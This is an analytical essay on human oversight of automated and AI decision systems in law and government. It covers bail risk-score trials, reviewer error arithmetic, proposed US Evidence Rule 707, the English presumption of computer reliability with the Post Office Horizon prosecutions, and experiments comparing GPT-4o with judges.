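Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's, emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion protects people only if officials override the right results, and most of the studies Green cites found that officials don't. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

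Rules on meaningful involvement generally call for the reviewer to understand the system and weigh other information. But in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias, in which people miss problems because the system gave no alert or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Review is difficult partly because agencies adopt software that outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its output. But Green also mentions child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many erroneous risk scores.

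Green's other criticism is that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and that a court worried about the score's accuracy should have examined it. He is right about the second point, but a score can reasonably change some sentences without being the only basis for any of them.

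He would have agencies justify each high-stakes system before using it. They would have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that the proposed human oversight works in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

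Testing the reviewers is the best part of this proposal, because a council vote is unlikely to uncover a coding error. Green's default is less convincing, because when the evidence is unclear he would generally leave the decision to humans alone, without asking for similar evidence that they decide well. He makes an exception for trustworthy algorithms and decisions that need little discretion. A well-tested tax calculator fits that exception, and Green accepts that too much human involvement could make its results worse.

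### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a statistical risk score on real defendants from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners decided whether people who had just been arrested could leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or had to deposit cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers received the score, called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses age, criminal history and the current charge to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

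*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Commissioner set cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
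| Commissioner gave a signature bond when the formula recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |

When commissioners did not see the recommendation, their decisions matched it in 69.9% of cases. Showing it to commissioners raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so a high rate of agreement with software is weak evidence that people are deferring to it.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. If a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. In the group without the score, 600 get signature bonds and behave well, compared with 580 in the group with the score. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so about 20 more of them must have faced unnecessary cash bail in the group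 with the score. The total number who faced it in either group remains unknown.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. Commissioners also didn't reliably override the recommendation in the right cases. But the formula would have done worse on its own. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners without the score set it in 25%, and much of the additional bail would have been unnecessary. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information, was also harsher than the commissioners.

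The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the score shifted decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the score and 58% without it. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

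Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score contained little useful information, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail would also have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, by their estimate. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether commissioners can spot a wrong score, because following or overriding a weak score could change little when bail itself had so little effect. It is better evidence that combining a person's judgment with a system's does not automatically improve decisions.

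According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report on these findings came four years later.

### When judges override a score

Other studies of judges also find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and found at most modest effects on decisions and no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. They mistakenly say that judges in Dane County who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that was the rate of agreement when judges did not see it.

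Judges in Virginia often departed from the advice of a tool that identified offenders who could avoid prison. The tool's influence declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it. But the departures weren't always improvements. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which may reflect racial bias.

Another study, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm and found that some outperformed it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The sample is small, but the results suggest agencies should choose reviewers by testing how well they override the system, since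 seniority may be a poor guide.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

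These results weaken Green's claim that people defer too much, at least for judges, but they are consistent with his claim that people often choose the wrong results to override.

### From predictions to calculations

All of these studies concern predictions. Errors in calculations should be easier to catch, provided the reviewer has the records and enough time. A caseworker can check what someone earned in March and recalculate the benefit, whereas a commissioner can't look up whether a defendant will return to court. But automation bias may be a greater problem for caseworkers. Judges have their own opinions about defendants and frequently disagree with a score, while a caseworker whose software has been right 2,000 times in a row has little reason to keep checking.

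Some evidence comes from Maryland, where people fill in worksheets to calculate the sentence that the state's advisory guidelines recommend. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) found calculation errors in 10% of these recommendations and compared how judges responded to correct and incorrect figures. People made these errors, but a judge faces much the same problem when software produces a wrong number.

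Bushway and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations influenced sentences for property crimes, which judges see often. For rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing rules, both correct and incorrect recommendations had more influence. Judges may not have noticed the errors in property cases, since they were free to ignore the guidelines anyway. Still, people are plausibly best at resisting a wrong figure when they already know roughly what it should be. Agencies probably want software most for the complicated cases in which an ordinary reviewer is least able to check it, so those cases should go to specialists.

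An agency could test its reviewers more easily than Dane County could test its commissioners, because a calculation has a right answer. It could take 500 solved cases, put errors in 50 of them, and have half the staff calculate each result before seeing the software's figure. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision first improved how people used an algorithm's advice, which also supports having staff in English prisons do their paper checks without seeing the software's result. The agency should also count how often reviewers change correct results, because counting only the errors they catch would overrate reviewers who change too many.

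### When reviewing every case makes things worse

In a hypothetical example, a system decides 10,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches half of the errors, and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results, so she removes five errors and adds about 100. The table compares this with a system that gets 10% of its cases wrong.

| | System with 10 errors | System with 1,000 errors |
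|---|---|---|
| Errors removed by the reviewer | 5 | 500 |
| Errors added by the reviewer | about 100 | 90 |
| Errors after review | about 105 | 590 |

The same reviewer makes the accurate system about ten times worse and removes 41% of the errors from the bad one. If *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *c* the share of errors she catches, and *w* the share of correct results she wrongly changes, review reduces the number of errors only when

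*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The two sides are equal when *e* = *w* / (*c* + *w*). With the numbers above, that is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. If the system's error rate is lower than that, her review adds more errors than it removes. For a much better reviewer, who catches 90% of errors and wrongly changes only 0.1% of correct results, the break-even error rate is about 0.11%, or 11 errors in 10,000 cases.

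Even when a colleague must approve every change, review can leave an agency with more errors than it started with. Suppose there are ten errors at first, and a reviewer proposes correcting five of them but also proposes 100 changes that would each introduce a new error. If the colleague accepts all five corrections and rejects 90 of the bad changes, the agency ends up with 15 errors, ten of them new and five that the reviewer missed.

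At ten minutes per case, reviewers need about 1,667 hours to check 10,000 cases. That is 333 hours for each error they remove from the accurate system, compared with a little over three hours for the inaccurate one.

Before deciding how to review cases, an agency needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong. It can estimate this by having specialists carefully recalculate a random sample. If the error rate is high, it makes sense to review every case while the developer fixes the system. But this should be temporary, because even after review, 590 people in the example still have the wrong result.

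If the error rate is very low, reviewing a sample of cases, along with a closer review of those likely to be wrong, is usually better than reviewing every case. Suppose eight of the accurate system's ten errors are among 200 cases in which two databases disagree. Reviewing only those 200 would remove four errors and add about two, whereas reviewing all 10,000 would add many more errors than it removed.

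Appeals can handle much of the rest when mistakes are small, reversible and obvious to the person affected. They can't replace sampling, because many people with wrong results never appeal, as happened in Michigan.

An error count also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a software error could keep someone in prison for an extra month, and a reviewer's mistake would only delay a decision by an hour, checking every case could be worthwhile even if the software's error rate is very low. The reviewer should then send doubtful results to a specialist instead of changing them herself.

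### Three ways to involve a person

Reviewers may do better if the system requests their input before it has finished. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the law pays too little attention to when systems request human input. They borrow from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute, the idea of a program that can pause to get an answer from an "oracle", which here is a person. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs, and they don't count being able to stop the program.

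The table applies their three categories to the divorced American parent, who owes $3,948 as a head of household or $5,020 as a single filer.

| Form of involvement | Real questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | An officer sees a bill for $5,020 and can approve or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the final output | The software calculates both bills and the officer chooses one |
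| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The software asks about the child and the household, and uses each answer in its next step |

In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one reduction" and involved interaction to a "Turing reduction." The practical difference also depends on how much people can handle. In principle, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one list of every possible combination of answers, but the list would have 1,048,576 entries, too many for anyone to use.

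Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction because a person who sees only the final output may not know how the machine reached it. Each real question shows the person part of the process and gives them a chance to correct it. They think trivial monitoring is too weak to satisfy laws that require effective oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Their argument partly answers Green, since a reviewer who performs badly at the end of a process might do better in a different role. But it is based on theory and case studies, and they did not run an experiment comparing the three designs. More questions also give people more chances to make mistakes, so a tax program should ask an officer about the child's home and leave the arithmetic to the computer.

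They also describe a trade-off between explainability and responsibility, which they call unavoidable. With endpoint action, it is fairly clear who chose the final result, but the computation before that choice may be opaque. With involved interaction, the questions and answers make the process easier to follow, but it is harder to determine which human or machine decision caused a bad result.

For rule-based calculations, the problem is often less severe than they suggest. An investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. If the only mistake was recording five months at the parent's home instead of seven, correcting it lowers her bill by $1,072, and whoever entered the wrong number caused the overcharge.

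But this test can fail when either of two mistakes would produce the same result. Suppose one officer enters the wrong number of months and another wrongly records that the parent paid less than half the household costs. Either mistake alone makes her file as single, so correcting only one leaves the bill at $5,020. Each officer could truthfully say that fixing his own mistake would have changed nothing. The investigator has to correct both, and then a court still has to decide how to divide the responsibility.

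Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure by several employers. In 2006 the House of Lords divided liability by each employer's share of the exposure, because nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. Parliament restored full liability for each employer in mesothelioma cases later that year. The idea is reasonable, but asbestos exposure is much easier to measure than the contribution of a badly worded question.

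### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold someone responsible for an automated system's behavior even though she had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The ethnography organization EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of its operator.

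A common example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision. It failed to recognize what it had detected, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Prosecutors charged the employee with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, according to Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

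The employee was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave them almost nothing to do. Chiodo and colleagues also attribute the crash to the late warning, unrealistic expectations of the driver and the company's poor safety culture. The pedestrian might have survived if the employee had been more attentive, but another bored employee could easily have made the same mistake.

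After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green points out that the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the chief was responsible for giving them a tool he knew was unreliable.

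Caseworkers can be in a worse position than the investigators. Htin notes that a social worker who overrides a risk score may be blamed for ignoring the data if a tragedy follows, and one who accepts it may be blamed if the score turns out to discriminate.

### Negligence and the cost of checking

Negligence law can make this problem worse if courts expect a person to catch errors that nobody could reliably catch. Htin analyzes it with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which someone is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

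Suppose a benefits program makes 100,000 decisions a year, and one in 1,000 wrongly costs a claimant $6,000. The expected loss is $6 per decision. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check a decision properly, at a cost of $15, the formula doesn't require her to check every one. But if the agency could prevent half of the errors with $50,000 of testing, it would avoid $300,000 in losses. The agency would be negligent if it skipped the testing, and the caseworker would not be negligent merely for failing to recalculate each benefit. (These numbers are also invented.)

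This assumes that the agency owes claimants a duty of care, which Justice Murphy doubted in the Robodebt litigation. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding who should take precautions than for predicting whether a claimant would win.

Htin proposes separate duties for deployers and developers. A deployer would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. It would also have to train reviewers on cases in which the system fails. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognized risk-management standard. Both would have to monitor the system and report serious failures.

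These duties would put more responsibility on the organizations that can change the system. The developer's defense is the weak point, because a company could have complete risk-management documents and still sell a program that miscalculates benefits. For legal calculations, courts could ask for better evidence, such as how often the program was wrong on cases with known answers and how many of those errors trained reviewers caught.

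## How courts treat a machine's output as evidence

A court sees error rates like these only if someone is required to produce them. In US federal courts, a party that presents an expert's calculation must first show that the calculation is reliable. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them reason to doubt it, and this presumption contributed to hundreds of wrongful convictions in the Post Office scandal. Both rules apply to the parties' evidence, and judges' own use of AI raises other problems.

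### Questioning an expert and questioning a printout

Suppose the IRS claims that the divorced American parent owes $5,020, and an accountant testifies to that figure. The parent's lawyer can ask which filing status the accountant used, why, and what the tax would be if the child had lived with her for seven months. The accountant has to answer under oath and may concede that the tax is $3,948. If the IRS instead presents a printout through the clerk who ran the program, the clerk can't answer these questions, because the clerk doesn't know how the program chose the status.

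Rerunning a rule-based program's calculation or searching its error logs may reveal more than cross-examination would, but the developer or deployer usually controls access to the program and its logs. A lawyer could question a language model, but its explanations can be misleading.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses. Before a jury hears an expert's opinion, the party offering it must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

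1. The expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An accountant who never asked where the child lived would fail the second test, and one who knew but applied the wrong filing status would fail the fourth. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it produces errors, and whether other specialists accept it.

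Rule 702 covers software that a testifying expert relies on, but it does not clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button." Such output only has to pass a lower test called authentication, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process gives accurate results. A written certificate can sometimes replace a live witness. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a starker example from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, in which no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

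### The August 2025 draft of Rule 707

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a new Rule 707 for comment, with the US Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period opened that August. The draft rule applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. It would have covered, for example, an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

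Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might seem to include emails, faxes and copies of a phone's contents. The draft also exempted "simple scientific instruments," which critics found vague. A thermometer clearly fits the exemption. A spreadsheet is simple but hardly a scientific instrument. A breath-test machine is harder to classify, because the police use it routinely but its software can be wrong.

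Simplicity was also a poor reason for an exemption, since Robodebt's income averaging was simple too.

### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three revised versions on May 7, 2026. One would always have required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable, and another would have required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred a version stricter than the published draft but less strict than these two.

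This version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence," defined as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. It writes out the four tests instead of referring to Rule 702. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances," the judge can accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The party offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.

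The redraft replaces the exemption for simple instruments with an exception for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance from Google Maps.

The accompanying note tells judges to reject the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. An expert can overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. The note also tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the case, whether independent evaluators and the other party had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

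However, the expert may only have to satisfy the judge, perhaps in writing, and the jury could then see the output without hearing from anyone who understands it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, raises this problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. This is a weak remedy because automation bias can persist despite such instructions. Requiring an expert at trial would work better, though it would make Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702.

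### Arguments over the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 because AI output often functions like expert testimony and parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation With Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool police use on phones. She thought a plain copy of the phone's contents may not need an expert, but if an AI tool then infers relationships from the messages, it is doing an analyst's job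 and a court should test it as it would test an analyst.

In response to the proposed federal rule on AI evidence offered without an expert, the Department of Justice said that the problem had not yet arisen and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. It also worried that the rule would cover familiar technologies that include some AI. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence because it might seem to permit leaving the expert out. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, answered that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive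 Votes*.

Roth is right about that, and the redraft's presumption in favor of an expert mostly addresses the foundation's concern. The department's argument from the lack of cases is less persuasive than it looks, because there may be no ruling to find if no rule gives a defendant clear grounds to object. The department is also the party that would most often have to comply in criminal trials. Its complaint about definitions is stronger than its argument about cases.

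One witness at a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted separate standards for machines, because Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses." The drafters objected that when an expert uses AI, a judge would have to apply one standard to the expert and another to the software.

Bellin would instead extend the ban on hearsay to statements by AI, with suitable exceptions. The ban generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court to prove that it was true. The committee thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and a machine can't be cross-examined. A bigger worry for legal calculations is the existing exception for routine business records, which makes the opponent show that a record is untrustworthy. If courts applied that exception to AI, a company could get its automated accounts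 admitted fairly easily, which would be close to the English approach.

The committee unanimously agreed in May to keep studying the redraft with technical experts and practicing lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, citing the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI.

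### A spreadsheet, a tax program and a language model

Suppose prosecutors in a fraud trial have to show how much tax a shopkeeper evaded, and they offer a computer's figure without expert testimony.

The redraft would not apply to a spreadsheet that adds up 600 invoices, because it makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. That is sensible, since the defense can check the sum. But suppose only the invoices from October to December survive, showing $30,000 in unreported sales, and the spreadsheet multiplies this by four to get $120,000 for the year. If the shop mostly sells Christmas decorations, that estimate is far too high. The redraft probably still wouldn't apply, since few people would consider multiplication to be AI. The defense would have to challenge whoever chose the formula, and a judge could require that person to qualify as an expert under Rule 702.

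A rule-based tax program is a harder case. An official who testified that the shopkeeper owed a certain amount under the tax code would often count as an expert, so the August draft would probably have covered the program's figure. Under the redraft, the program arguably makes "decisions." But the note also refers judges to Congress's fuller description of AI systems, which says they build models from data and use them to draw inferences. An ordinary tax program does neither, so the redraft would probably not cover it.

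To avoid covering emails and faxes, the committee limited the rule to AI, which would also exclude Robodebt and MiDAS, the kind of software behind some of the worst failures. The limit was unnecessary because the draft already applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, and an email normally would not. It would have been better to keep that condition and drop the reference to AI.

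A language model that read the shop's records and produced a tax figure would clearly fall under the redraft. An expert could describe the model's training but probably not explain the figure, so the prosecution would need validation studies. No judge should accept GPT-6's 66% success rate on whole returns as a low error rate. The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the method is reliable, so being right 51% of the time isn't enough. Even a much better score on invented returns with complete records would be weak evidence of the model's accuracy for a shop with missing invoices. If the model had written a program and the prosecution offered the program's result, an expert could check the code line by line, but the program might not count as AI.

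### Where the English presumption came from

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English criminal law once required a party relying on a computer's output as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of its output.

The courts did not demand much proof that a computer was working properly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerized till records because she knew how the system worked in practice, and it did not require her to be a computer expert. In 1997 it held that a breath-test machine's wrong clock did not matter because it had no effect on the alcohol reading.

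The Law Commission recommended repeal that year. It thought the requirement was becoming impractical as systems grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from wrong data. Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from April 2000. Courts then presumed that computers were in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary, as they already did for mechanical devices such as traffic lights.

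The presumption has limits. If a computer's output depends on information from a person, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate. Once a defendant produces some evidence of a malfunction, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working properly.

The commission's reasoning works for a shop till, where a customer will complain about a wrong total. It works much less well for a large network, where a bug that occasionally corrupts one branch's accounts is neither obvious nor a data entry mistake. The reasoning also makes the user a suspect, since it implies that computers rarely go wrong and that a wrong balance must therefore be the fault of whoever typed in the figures.

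### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was a conventional accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to use it, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls, some of which did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases.

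Lee Castleton ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington and phoned the Post Office's helplines 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office brought a civil claim against him for about £25,000. Castleton could not afford a lawyer for the trial, and in 2007 the judge found no evidence that Horizon was faulty. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did have an expert when she was tried in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data from Horizon. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had documented a bug that could misstate branch balances, but the prosecution did not disclose it. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

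A civil claim by 555 people, *Bates v Post Office*, exposed Horizon's faults. In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found a material risk that the system's bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal costs and litigation funding took all but about £12 million, an average of roughly £22,000 per claimant. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had treated Horizon's figures as unquestionable and had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

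The presumption was only part of the cause. In Misra's case, the defense challenged Horizon, and the prosecution's failure to disclose what it knew did more damage than the presumption. But most defendants had no expert, and many pleaded guilty, sometimes to avoid a more serious charge. The presumption made Horizon's figures very hard for them to contest, especially because the Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having problems.

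Bringing back section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements in almost the same words, declaring that to the best of their knowledge the system had been operating properly. Such a certificate is weak evidence if the person signing it hasn't looked at the error logs.

### The 2025 call for evidence

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted to separate evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. It also suggested exempting breath-test readings from any change, for fear of burdening routine prosecutions. The call for evidence closed in April 2025.

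The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. It found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. Reform has been slow, and Parliament does not appear to have replaced the presumption by late 2026.

The ministry's distinction is better than the American one between AI and other software, because it would cover Horizon. But its exclusion of breath-test readings is doubtful, since the machine calculates the alcohol level from a measurement.

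### Who has to prove what

| Approach | Who must act first | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| US, output without an expert, current rules | The party using the output | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the process is accurate |
| US, May 2026 redraft | The party using AI output | That it is probably reliable, ordinarily through an expert |
| England, criminal trial | The party challenging the output | Some evidence of a malfunction, after which the prosecution must prove that the computer worked properly |

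In England, a defendant only has to raise the issue, but this is harder than it looks because the evidence is usually in the prosecutor's or supplier's files. Castleton knew that his figures looked wrong, but he had no way to tell which bug was responsible.

The American redraft puts the cost on whoever wants to use the machine. This protects a poor defendant against a prosecutor's AI, but she bears the cost if she wants to use AI herself. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical defendant in a fraud trial who offers an AI-produced forensic accounting report to rebut the government's case. The government can call its own accountants, while the defendant may have used AI because she couldn't afford one. The exception for validation studies could help her, but only if someone else has already published such studies.

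Neither approach helps people much when they dispute a small tax bill or a benefit debt, because the bodies that hear those cases often use looser rules of evidence. The U.S. Tax Court, for example, has a simplified procedure for disputes of up to $50,000 and can then accept any evidence it considers probative. In such a case, the parent's best protection is the right to see the full calculation.

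Like the English presumption, the federal committee's separate draft on deepfakes puts the first burden on the challenger, who must present evidence that an item is fake before the other side has to prove that it is probably genuine. This means parties don't have to authenticate every video. Placing the first burden on the challenger also seems fairer for deepfakes than for Horizon, because a person accused on the basis of a fake video at least knows where she was that day.

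The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists and lawyers proposed a better rule to the Ministry of Justice in 2020. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known errors, audits and history of changes. If those records cast doubt on the output, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected it. Disclosure would take little work for the operator of a well-run system, who should have the records anyway, and the other side would not need an expert just to discover a problem. Under this rule, Misra's lawyers would have received Fujitsu's note about the bug before her trial began.

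## AI judges: how models decide and how the public responds

Rules of evidence govern the machine output that parties bring to court, but judges also use AI themselves. A language model could in principle replace the judge, and researchers have tested this by giving models experimental cases that real judges had already decided. The best models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Legal scholars disagree about whether this makes the models better judges, and members of the public tend to rate AI judges as less fair than human ones.

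### A war crimes appeal in four versions

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each had an hour to uphold or reverse the same conviction on appeal. The researchers adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. The main legal question was whether prosecutors must prove that a defendant "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

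Some judges received an earlier appeal decision that did not require this proof, which pointed toward upholding the conviction, while the others received one that required it, which pointed toward reversal. Both decisions were real, and neither was strictly binding. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, while Borislav Vuković showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, this difference was not supposed to matter. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

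In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o 25 times. GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model when they began. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent.

The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
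|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored sympathy, much as the students did, while sympathy influenced the judges. The best evidence is in the first row, where the precedent supported upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction, but most judges reversed it and the model never did.

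GPT-4o's results are worse in the lower half of the table. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent required it to reverse, so only 61 of its 100 decisions matched the precedent. The judges did worse, with 13 of 31, but the students did slightly better than the model. GPT-4o may have favored upholding convictions because most real appeals fail.

The judges' percentages are also unreliable, since each is based on ten judges or fewer. Judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent was on his side, which makes little sense. The law was unsettled, too. The tribunal acquitted Perišić on appeal in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved specific direction, then decided in another case a year later that they did not have to prove it.

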